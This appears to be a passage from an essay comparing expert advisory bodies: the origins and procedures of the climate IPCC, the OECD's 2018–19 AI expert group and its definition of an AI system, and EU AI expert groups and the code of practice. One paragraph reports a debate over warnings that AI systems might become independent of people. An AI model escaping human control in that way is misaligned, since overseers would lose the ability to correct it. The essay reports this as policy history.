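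Agrawala doubts that science could support a single threshold for so many different natural and social systems, even ten years later. He also argues that calling one rate of warming "tolerable" and a faster one "dangerous" is a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make. Research on tree migration cannot settle whose interests should come first. A rate that most forests could survive might still be too fast for a low-lying island, and people in a coal-mining region might accept some damage to forests to keep their jobs.

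Experts can meet much of the second objection by stating a target as a conditional, such as "if governments want forests to keep pace with the climate, warming must stay below 0.1°C per decade." Governments can then accept or reject the aim, and other scientists can check whether the number follows from it. The Bellagio group came fairly close to this because it explained where its figures came from, but it also recommended them as goals.

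The group also argued on practical grounds that if governments waited until the uncertainty was acceptably small, most responses would come too late. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told the US Senate in 1988 that the decision to act was a value judgement, not a scientific one, and then said that his own values favoured buying some insurance. This seems a reasonable way for an expert to propose a target. Experts who refuse to name a number also affect the outcome, because officials can more easily postpone dealing with a problem when nobody has told them how much is too much.

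The proposal had some effect, though its numbers were not adopted. In June 1988, during a severe heatwave in the United States, Canada hosted a conference in Toronto with 341 delegates from 46 countries. Jill Jäger, who had edited the Bellagio report, wrote the background paper. The conference called for carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 20 per cent from their 1988 level by 2005, a much smaller cut than the Bellagio group thought necessary. Accounts of the figure's origin differ. An energy working group seems to have added 10 per cent from greater efficiency to 10 per cent from cleaner sources, and campaigners pressed for the combined figure. Franz concludes that science contributed very little to the figure, but that the idea of setting targets and dates had spread from Bellagio.

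### Why Washington wanted governments in the room

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had led the ozone negotiations and wanted to repeat their success. After the 1985 conference he wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action on climate. A board of officials from several US agencies discussed the letter in 1986 and could not agree on an answer.

The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects rivalry played a part, because the department had been running its own assessment and competing with the Villach organisers for the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency supported a convention, but wanted governments to help assess the disputed science first.

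The agencies agreed to recommend an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. Officials who disagreed about climate change could support this because the Department of Energy got its official experts, the White House got more time, and the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency got foreign governments involved in a process that might lead to a treaty. The agencies also wanted the WMO to share control with UNEP, partly because Tolba had alienated some American allies during the ozone talks.

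The WMO's executive council asked for an intergovernmental mechanism in June 1987, months before the Bellagio workshop and a year before the Toronto conference. Agrawala uses this chronology to correct Oppenheimer's 1989 account, in which the Bellagio report led to the Toronto conference, which then gave impetus to the IPCC.

Oppenheimer gave a different account after the IPCC shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize. He reported that Bill Nitze, a State Department official, had written to him that the United States backed the panel partly to stop activists like Oppenheimer from controlling the agenda. The claim rests on that one letter, and it makes Oppenheimer's own group look important. It may still well be true of American support in 1988, and Franz also found that governments distrusted the advisory group.

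American officials did most of the work of designing the panel, with the WMO closely involved. In March 1988 the WMO asked governments whether they wanted to join, and the panel first met that November in Geneva. The delegates chose Bolin, a member of the old advisory group, as chairman. At Tolba's suggestion they formed three working groups, on the science, the impacts and the possible responses. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States chaired the groups, as their governments had arranged beforehand.

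The panel's first secretary was N. Sundararaman, an American government scientist on loan to the WMO. He had helped to draft the 1987 resolution and reportedly pressed his former colleagues in Washington to make the assessment broad. He had begun his career on an American assessment with a similarly wide scope and believed it was the right model. Much of the panel's scope therefore seems to be due to him.

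### How the advisory group ended

Nobody formally abolished the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Many of its members dropped out after the Toronto conference, according to a 1999 article by Agrawala quoted on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays. In 1990 Goodman's institute, by then renamed the Stockholm Environment Institute, published the workshop results in four volumes, but the IPCC's first report eclipsed them that year. The advisory group held its last meeting at a world climate conference that autumn.

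In November 1990 James Dooge, who had spoken for ICSU at Villach, asked the WMO to either abolish the group or give it regular funding and a clear role. All Our Yesterdays' *November 3, 1990* (2023) quotes Agrawala as writing that the WMO never replied. Dooge called the group's fate "death by starvation".

According to the International Science Council, ICSU's successor, policymakers wanted a body controlled by representatives whom each country had appointed. That is probably right, but the advisory group's failure is poor evidence against independent experts in general. The group had no government members, but it also lacked money and a duty to report. A group with a proper budget and an audience obliged to listen might have lasted longer. The early ozone assessments had little government involvement and few formal rules, yet a convention followed. A chapter on the IPCC's *origin and design*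 cites Haas and Stevens's 2011 argument that science has more potential influence when it is more independent of policy.

Agrawala replies that climate change was a harder problem than ozone. Cutting emissions would affect energy and land use, on which whole economies depend, so governments were unlikely to act on findings they had no part in producing. His argument is good, though it relies mainly on comparing climate with ozone and acid rain.

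### Authors, reviewers and delegates

An IPCC assessment begins with a meeting of government delegates, who set the agenda. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and the scientists who chair each working group choose the authors. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and then governments and experts comment on the second. For one of the 1995 reports, 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the review of the first draft.

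When the experts have finished revising, delegates review a short summary for policymakers line by line, and all of them must agree on the wording. They accept the long underlying chapters without that scrutiny. Governments therefore have most control over the summary, while the experts have most control over the chapters, which few officials read.

Some of these rules came later. For the panel's first assessment in 1990, the working group on responses, made up largely of lawyers and negotiators, did not require peer review. Fossil-fuel lobbyists then attacked the panel's credibility, treaty negotiations made its assessments more consequential, and in 1993 governments adopted formal review procedures for all three working groups.

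Agrawala found several weaknesses in the review. Industry groups submitted the same comments through individual experts, associations and the American government, which made a minority view look more common than it was. Reviewers who agreed with a draft seldom said so. Authors could also ignore their critics. In 1995 one chapter valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones, and the working group's report failed to win approval that July. As at Bellagio, experts had put a contested value judgement into a technical document, but this time governments could delay it.

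### What governments gained and gave up

Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention, told Agrawala that taking part in the panel had educated officials and made them more willing to negotiate. He thought the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without it. Ripert was not a neutral witness, because he had chaired one of the panel's committees, but he had also seen what persuaded the negotiators.

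Fourteen countries from outside the OECD attended the panel's first plenary meeting in 1988, 48 attended in 1990, and 98 in 1995. Bolin had argued that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part, and the panel spent almost half its trust fund's annual budget on bringing their experts to meetings. Brazil and Mexico still distrusted the panel and pressed for the UN General Assembly to take over the treaty talks, which it did in 1990.

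Governments also gained some control over what the public would read, and they used it largely to argue about emphasis. Developing countries wanted the summaries to stress that rich countries had caused most past emissions, while rich countries wanted them to stress that most future emissions would come from developing countries. Both statements were defensible, so the scientists could not settle the argument by pointing to an error. A British diplomat recalled that the 1990 plenary in Sundsvall, Sweden, ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

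The summaries could still be clear. In 1990 the panel predicted that, without new policies, the world would warm faster in the next century than it had in the past 10,000 years. Oppenheimer suspects this surprised American officials, who had expected the scientists to take years and then fail to express themselves in plain English. In 1995 delegates approved a sentence about "a discernible human influence on climate", and American negotiators cited it when arguing for a binding treaty.

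Governments gave up specific advice in exchange. The IPCC avoids recommending policies, so its reports contain nothing like the Bellagio speed limit. Officials can learn from them what different amounts of warming would probably do, but not which amount to aim for.

They also gave up speed, because drafting and review usually took one and a half to two years. In 1994 Raúl Estrada, who had succeeded Ripert as chairman of the negotiations, complained that the panel had a kind of "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome". He said it had helped create the convention but, when asked to support it, replied that it had its own programme of work. Estrada had hoped to use the results of a workshop planned for April when his negotiators met in August, but the panel postponed the workshop until October.

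The panel responded with short technical papers, which took about six months. It drew them from a report that governments had already approved, so it avoided another line-by-line session.

### The panel in 2026

The approval rules now affect when the panel can publish as well as what it can say. The scientists leading the three working groups for its seventh assessment proposed that governments approve all three reports by September 2028, two months before UN talks at which countries are due to review their progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Robert Vautard, one of these scientists, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that delegates usually approve such a timetable within minutes. This time they have argued about it since early 2024. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that at Addis Ababa in October 2026 they failed to agree on it for the sixth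 time running.

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in time for the 2028 talks. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran and four other countries as preferring 2029 for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions. China and Kenya have also resisted the faster schedule.

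The countries asking for more time say scientists from poorer countries need it to publish their research and take part, since panel work is unpaid. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, argues that a very quick process would not be inclusive. Critics see this as a stalling tactic and point out that some of the objectors are oil producers. Both may be right, since a government that wants delay can use a fair complaint about inclusion to get it. The dispute has also hurt small delegations, because the Addis Ababa meeting overran and some of their members had to go home before it ended.

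The United States has left the panel its officials did much to design. It sent no delegation to a session in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, and the Trump administration barred federal employees from working on the next report. In January 2026 the president announced that the country would withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC (Pulver, *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*). For UN bodies, his order defines withdrawal as ending participation and funding as far as the law permits.

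Pielke (2026), in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States*, argues that leaving is a mistake on the administration's own terms, because the United States helped create the panel as a check on climate activism. The American absence has left the panel without its largest funder, though it did not start the timetable dispute, which began a year earlier.

Money soon became a second problem when the October session ended without a budget for 2027. In November, scientists working on the new reports published an open letter about the funding shortage and the timetable (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). Governments met again online and agreed the budget on 4 December. They put off the timetable until their next meeting in person, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*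 (2026). The next session is due in Singapore in March 2027.

Agrawala suggested in 1997 that a large majority should be able to approve a summary, so that one or two governments could not hold up everyone else. The same rule might produce a date if it were applied to the timetable. But the objectors now include China and India, and outvoting them would weaken their sense that the findings are partly their own, which was the main reason for bringing governments into the panel.

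## 2018–2024: the OECD expert group and the Global Partnership on AI

On the climate panel, experts write the chapters and government delegates approve the summary, a process that can take years. The OECD used a much quicker version of this arrangement for AI. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of officials from member countries, agreed to form a group of experts to propose principles for AI. The committee planned to turn the proposal into a formal OECD recommendation during 2019.

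The group was known as AIGO, for AI Group of experts at the OECD. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019, and at a summit in Dubai that February. An MIT research initiative and the United Arab Emirates' AI ministry each hosted one meeting, and both institutions also had people in the group.

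### Fifty-five members

The OECD published a list of the group's 55 members and their delegations. National delegations from 23 countries supplied 31 members, and the European Commission supplied two. Nine more came from the standing committees through which outside interests take part in the OECD's digital work: four from the business committee, two each from the trade union and civil society committees, and one from the internet engineers' committee. The remaining 13 were experts the OECD had invited.

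These figures understate how many members came from companies. Two of the business committee's four members worked for IBM and Microsoft. The list gives no employer for the other two, but the OECD (2020) later identified one of them, Norberto Andrade, as a Facebook manager. Five of the invited experts also came from companies or their laboratories, including Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. That makes nine, compared with two trade unionists.

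The figures also don't show that six of the 31 national members, including both of Japan's, were academics at universities or research institutes. The other 25 were officials or advisers to ministers. Together with the two members from the Commission and one from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, they made up about half the group.

AIGO was very different from the 1985 Villach conference, whose organisers had asked scientists to set their governments' policies aside. AIGO's chairman, Wonki Min, was a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which received the group's proposal. AIGO was not an epistemic community in Haas's sense either, since its members included a privacy campaigner, a trade unionist and a Microsoft policy director, who had little reason to agree on what AI would do to society or what governments should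 do about it.

### From proposal to Recommendation

After the Dubai meeting in February, the committee and the OECD's permanent staff prepared a draft from AIGO's final document and consulted other parts of the organisation. The committee approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May.

The Recommendation has five principles for anyone who develops or operates AI. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be open to explanation and challenge, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. The Recommendation also makes five recommendations to governments: invest in research, support data and infrastructure, adapt their rules, prepare workers, and co-operate internationally. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding, but the OECD expects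 governments that sign up to do their best to carry it out.

AIGO had proposed the same structure. *AI at the OECD* (Wyckoff, 2019), slides by the director responsible for the work, lists the group's output as five principles, four policy recommendations and one on international co-operation. The committee had only about a month, so it probably did not rewrite much of the substance either. It may not have needed to, because officials who disliked a passage could have objected while they sat in the expert group.

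The OECD has described the group's role in several ways. Its summary of AIGO's own paper said the work "informed" the draft. By 2020 the OECD was calling the group's proposal the basis for the principles, and the OECD (2024) told its ministers that the group had "led" the work. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of the members worked, gives the group a more modest role, saying that the OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the principles. This account best fits the sequence of meetings.

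### What the unions got

The unions put their priorities in writing early, so researchers can compare them with the result. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a note by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), reports on AIGO's first meeting and lists these priorities, which were first set out in November 2017. TUAC complained that many proposals on AI and society were limited to education and training. It wanted money to help workers whose jobs changed, a role for collective bargaining, a right to an explanation, human command over AI systems, more public research, and compulsory simulation and validation when AI is tested.

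The Recommendation includes provisions similar to several of these. It lists labour rights among the values that AI developers and operators should respect. It calls on governments to ensure a fair transition for workers, partly through dialogue with employers and unions, and to support people who lose their jobs. It also provides that people harmed by an AI system's output should receive enough plain information to challenge it. In place of human command, it has the vaguer "capacity for human determination", which it gives as an example of a safeguard rather than as a rule.

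The OECD recommendation does not mention collective bargaining by name or include a transition fund. Compulsory testing was never likely, because OECD recommendations are not binding. The unions therefore seem to have done best where their request was general and required little of governments. Dür's warning applies even there, because many European governments already favoured dialogue with unions and help for displaced workers, and might have asked for the same sentences if no trade unionist had attended.

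### One definition in four texts

AIGO's definition of an AI system is the easiest part of its work to trace. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, led the subgroup responsible for defining AI. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* gives AIGO's full definition. The table compares it with the definitions in the 2019 Recommendation, the version that the OECD adopted in November 2023, and Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The article's text is in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

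| Element | AIGO | Recommendation, 2019 | Revision, 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| How it works | Perceives through inputs, builds models, uses "model inference" | Absent | "infers, from the input it receives" | Same as 2023 |
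| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Same | Adds "content" | Same as 2023 |
| What it affects | "real or virtual environments" | Same | "physical or virtual environments" | Same as 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Same | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Change after release | Absent | Absent | "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

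Four elements of AIGO's text remained in every version: an AI system is machine-based; it produces predictions, recommendations or decisions; these affect some environment; and systems vary in their autonomy.

The most important deletion was the idea that humans define the system's objectives. The OECD explained this with the example of ChatGPT. Nobody programmes objectives directly into such a system. It acquires them partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers shape its later behaviour. The OECD therefore allowed for implicit objectives. Adding "content" mattered less, because the OECD thought the older list already covered generated text and images and only wanted to make this clear.

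AIGO had spelled out the steps of inference in a long middle sentence, which the committee left out of the 2019 Recommendation. Inference here means using a model to compute an output from an input, as when a neural network labels a photograph "cat". The 2023 revision restored the idea in a few words. It could have come from AIGO's paper, but "inference" is such a common term in machine learning that the match is weak evidence.

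American law provides a better clue. The definition in section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code, as reproduced by Saint Louis University, repeats almost word for word the long sentence that the committee had dropped, including the unusual phrase about using model inference "to formulate options for information or action". The drafters of the American definition must therefore have had AIGO's own wording as well as the Recommendation, either directly or through a publication that repeated it.

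The EU text contains a similar clue. In 2023 the OECD dropped the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" because readers might think that a single system's autonomy varied over time. The EU kept the phrase alongside the OECD's new wording, so its drafters had not simply copied the 2023 text.

### Who was copying whom

The OECD and the EU seem to have influenced each other's definitions of AI. In 2024 the OECD told its ministers that the AI Act had adopted its updated definition, which is roughly true of the wording. But one reason the OECD gave for the update was to align the definition with rules under discussion in the EU and Japan. It also changed "real" to "physical" partly to match other international texts. The OECD was due to review the whole Recommendation within five years, but its members decided to revise the definition urgently before that review was complete.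 Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the revision anticipated its use in the EU law.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, uses almost the same definition of an AI system as the OECD. *AI Systems*, its guide to technical terms, uses "may" instead of the OECD's "can" to describe how a system's outputs influence an environment.

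The two definitions use similar words but differ in scope. AIGO's definition allowed for models that people build by hand. *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes clear that the EU's definition excludes systems that only follow rules defined solely by people. A program that applies a hand-written checklist might therefore count as AI under AIGO's definition but not under the Act. This difference matters more in the EU, where the definition helps to decide who has legal duties, than at the OECD, where it sets the scope of a non-binding commitment. The European Commission's guidelines break the EU definition into seven elements to help companies apply it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

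Text tracing shows fairly clearly that AIGO's wording reached American and European law. It is much weaker evidence that experts persuaded governments, because AIGO's own members included three American officials and two from the European Commission, which later proposed the AI Act. These officials could have taken the wording back to their institutions themselves, and some of it may have originated with them.

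Only 20 of the 42 governments that signed up to the OECD principles in May 2019 had a national member in AIGO. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the signatories as the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The 16 OECD members without a national member in AIGO could still comment through the committee, but the six non-members accepted a text that others had written. Their signatures are better evidence than Washington's or Brussels's that the wording appealed to governments that had not drafted it, although the text was non-binding and so committed them to little.

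Governments would still have needed a definition without AIGO, and would probably have found one. The OECD argues that a shared definition lets different countries' rules work together, which gives legislators a reason to use wording that others have already accepted. AIGO's text had this advantage early. The experts probably set the starting point for later arguments, a form of agenda-setting, rather than changing what any government wanted to regulate.

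### Adherents, revisions and a thousand policies

In June 2019, a month after the ministers' vote, G20 leaders met in Osaka and welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. This added the support of China and India, which had not signed the OECD version.

The number of adherents grew slowly after that. By December 2023 the OECD counted 46, made up of its 38 members and eight other countries. Colombia and Costa Rica, which were already adherents, had joined the OECD in the meantime, so the only new adherents in four and a half years were Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. The United Arab Emirates and Russia were not adherents, though both had had people in AIGO.

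Ministers revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024. The new text covers misinformation and deliberate misuse, and explicitly mentions environmental sustainability. Under the revised principles, there should also be ways to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The 2019 version of this principle covered safe operation, traceability and continuous risk management, but did not mention overriding or shutting down a system. This time a working party of government officials prepared the changes, after sending its delegates a questionnaire.

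The OECD's 2024 report is also its main evidence that the principles have had an effect. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 of the 46 adherents had one by early 2024. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The report compared national strategies with the principles, found much in common, and concluded that governments were implementing them.

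These figures are weak evidence that the principles shaped national strategies. National officials supply the entries, and the OECD is judging its own work. The principles are also so broad that almost any AI strategy will fit several of them, since most governments want growth and skills. National strategies must have had some influence on the principles too, because two AIGO members, Elissa Strome of Canada and Bertrand Pailhes of France, were already running their countries' AI strategies when they joined.

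The specific references in the report are more convincing. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies draw on the principles, and Japan cited them in major government initiatives. These references show that officials had read the principles, though the governments might have written similar policies without them.

### A permanent network

In July 2019 the committee decided to set up a permanent group of experts, the OECD Network of Experts on AI. The network first met in Paris in February 2020, with members from 30 countries. Its chairman, Adam Murray of the US State Department, had sat on AIGO and was also an American delegate to the committee. Several other AIGO members joined, including Clark, Grobelnik and Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft. At the Paris meeting the OECD also launched an online AI Policy Observatory, and Microsoft was one of the outside partners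 that supplied data or tools for it.

Under rules the OECD has since set out, governments and the four stakeholder committees nominate most of the network's members, and OECD staff may invite others. Each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Members serve for a year at a time, and the OECD normally doesn't pay them or cover their travel. The rules require impartiality, but unpaid work is easiest for people whose employers regard it as part of their job, which is more likely to be true of a company's policy director than of a researcher at a small charity.

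Members must keep discussions and papers confidential, and the OECD may publish summaries that leave out who said what. Confidentiality probably makes officials speak more frankly, but outsiders can't establish which member proposed a sentence, at least until the archives open.

In 2022 the committee turned the network's group on national policies into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance, reusing the initials AIGO. Its members are mainly national officials, according to the OECD, and the network advises them. The experts of 2018 drafted principles for ministers, while their successors send their work to the working party, which decides whether it goes any further.

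### The panel that Canada and France wanted

In December 2018, while the first AIGO was still meeting, Canada and France set out a mandate for a more ambitious project, an International Panel on AI. Its name echoed that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and it was one of the first official attempts at what people would later call an "IPCC for AI". When OECD ministers adopted the Recommendation the following May, they told the committee to take the initiative into account, along with other outside projects.

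The plan led to the Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments and experts together to work on AI. It did not lead to a panel that assesses research the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The partnership and the OECD's network are now close enough that the OECD tries to schedule its experts' in-person meetings to coincide with the partnership's.

Copying the climate panel would have been difficult in any case. Its slow reviews were tolerable because the underlying physics changed little from year to year, whereas the OECD had to rewrite even a two-sentence definition of an AI system after four and a half years because chatbots had made part of it wrong. The climate panel's work also had a clear use, since governments began negotiating a treaty soon after its first report. In 2018, governments were not negotiating a comparable treaty on AI.

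### Why a short task left a clearer mark

AIGO worked for six months, and wording it drafted is in force on both sides of the Atlantic. The permanent network has existed since 2020 but has produced much less that outsiders can identify. Many of the same people served on both, under the same committee, so the difference cannot be due mainly to talent or access.

The committee AIGO worked for had already decided that it wanted a recommendation in 2019, so a late or unusable proposal would have embarrassed the officials who had asked for it. A standing body, by contrast, usually has to persuade someone to want each report. At its first meeting, the network agreed that three subgroups would propose reports to the committee by the end of 2020. The committee could note these reports without acting on them, and no minister had to vote on them.

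The kind of product also mattered. A legislator can quickly copy a definition, but officials who read a research report must still work out what to do. Governments could also accept AIGO's principles without giving anything up, since AIGO asked for nothing as demanding as the Bellagio group's limits on warming.

Some of the contrast comes from the method. Text tracing finds reused phrases, so it favours bodies that write text for others to use. It could miss a report that changed how an official thought about AI, even if that report had more effect. The network's clearest success is also a reusable text, a framework for classifying AI systems. The network took up the subject at its first meeting, the OECD published the framework in 2022, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used it in its own guidance on AI risk.

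## 2018–2026: expert groups in the European Union

The OECD's experts wrote non-binding principles, but in the European Union expert advice has moved closer to binding law with each new body. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write voluntary ethics guidelines. In 2024 independent experts began drafting a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since June 2026 a scientific panel with a legal basis in the Act has had the power to formally warn the Commission about a dangerous model.

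### Half the seats for industry

The High-Level Expert Group had 52 members. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobbying associations. They found only four experts in ethics, and ten organisations that worked on consumer protection and civil rights. Companies had far fewer seats in the OECD's group, at least nine of 55.

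The German software company SAP had three links to the group. One of SAP's AI experts was a member, and so was the head of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association for the technology industry. The group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, complained that industry dominated the group. She also found it remarkable that it had no academic expert on data protection.

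The members published their non-binding ethics guidelines in April 2019, after nine months' work. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Under these requirements, for example, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they build it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives.

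The group published a second report in June 2019, with 33 recommendations on policy and investment. The European Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. The group finished its work in July 2020 with a self-assessment checklist for developers and a report on three sectors, including healthcare.

### The missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented Europe's universities in the group. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are.

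According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and covers tensions between principles that developers should weigh and document. In slides presented at the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) said that no non-negotiable red lines were left, though in some situations there might be no ethically acceptable trade-off. That exception leaves room for an absolute limit but does not specify which products a company must not build.

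Metzinger was a party to the dispute, but Pachl gave a similar account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, so their article does not include the companies' reasons. The companies could reasonably have argued that only elected legislators should ban things, and Metzinger himself wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". However, the document was voluntary and the phrase would not have bound companies, so those who fought it probably expected the wording to matter later.

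The group also removed a section on long-term risks, this time under pressure from academics. Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become independent of people, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but not something to ignore. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members saw superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic". Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on an ethics board, but many AI researchers without such ties also found these worries far-fetched in 2019.

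At least one outsider helped with the drafting. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was not a member of the group, writes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger prepared some text together towards the end, but that none of it appeared in the final version. If it had, the membership list would not have shown his contribution.

In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best text in the world on their subject. By "ethics washing" he meant that companies prolong an ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws. The group had suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late. The delay was short, and the Commission proposed the AI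 Act in April 2021.

### What came back in the AI Act

Article 5 of the Act, which lists prohibited practices, covers two of Metzinger's four examples. It bans social scoring, and it bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. AI systems that can pass as human are legal, but providers generally have to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

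The group can fairly claim some credit for the ban on social scoring. Its members discussed a ban in their workshops. They removed this red line from their guidelines, but their June 2019 recommendations called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities before Parliament had made any amendments. But Europeans had been criticising China's scoring schemes for years, and the Commission could have reached the same conclusion without an expert group.

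Parliament and the campaigners who lobbied it deserve more of the credit for several other prohibitions. The Commission did not propose banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, or the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. Negotiators added both bans during the legislative negotiations, after Parliament had asked for them.

The Commission, however, says that the group's concept of trustworthiness and its seven requirements guided the legislation. It also lists its February 2020 White Paper on AI among the documents that drew on the group's recommendations. Two months after the White Paper, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Both accounts can be true, since officials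 can use a report heavily and still leave out what some of its authors cared about most.

Several of the seven requirements did become legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. What they mean in practice depends largely on technical standards written by private bodies. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said they worked on the main European committee for AI standards. Of these, 78 came from companies or consultancies and 13 from civil society, so industry had another chance to shape the requirements after they had become law. The Commission replied that industry's majority was partly a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society was better represented than in other product safety work.

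### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The AI Act requires providers of these models to document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The details are in the code of practice. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, which takes more work.

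Thirteen experts chaired or vice-chaired the four working groups that drafted the code from September 2024. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also led an international report on AI safety. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest to the Commission's AI Office, which organised the process, and that nearly 400 organisations were involved. Nemitz and Oueslati's figure may be higher than 400 because it also counts individuals.

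Participants had very unequal access. Companies that develop general-purpose models could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American firms made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations were limited to large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them. The AI Office usually considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, and could respond to a speaker only with emojis. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office had promised to share minutes of the companies' workshops but had not done so.

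Civil society groups had their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials said then that only minor changes were still possible. Nemitz and Oueslati add that a few American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, so he may have learned this from former colleagues, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no source.

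In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but most of them could not speak in meetings. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said that letting civil society in while giving model providers direct access could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. There was also a practical reason to talk to the companies separately, since they know how their models work and would have to carry out whatever the chairs wrote.

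The AI Office had hired outside consultants to help run the process. Sources said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters, which gave them some of the influence that a secretariat usually has. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, a partner of several large model providers, had bought another, Intellera. The third was the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

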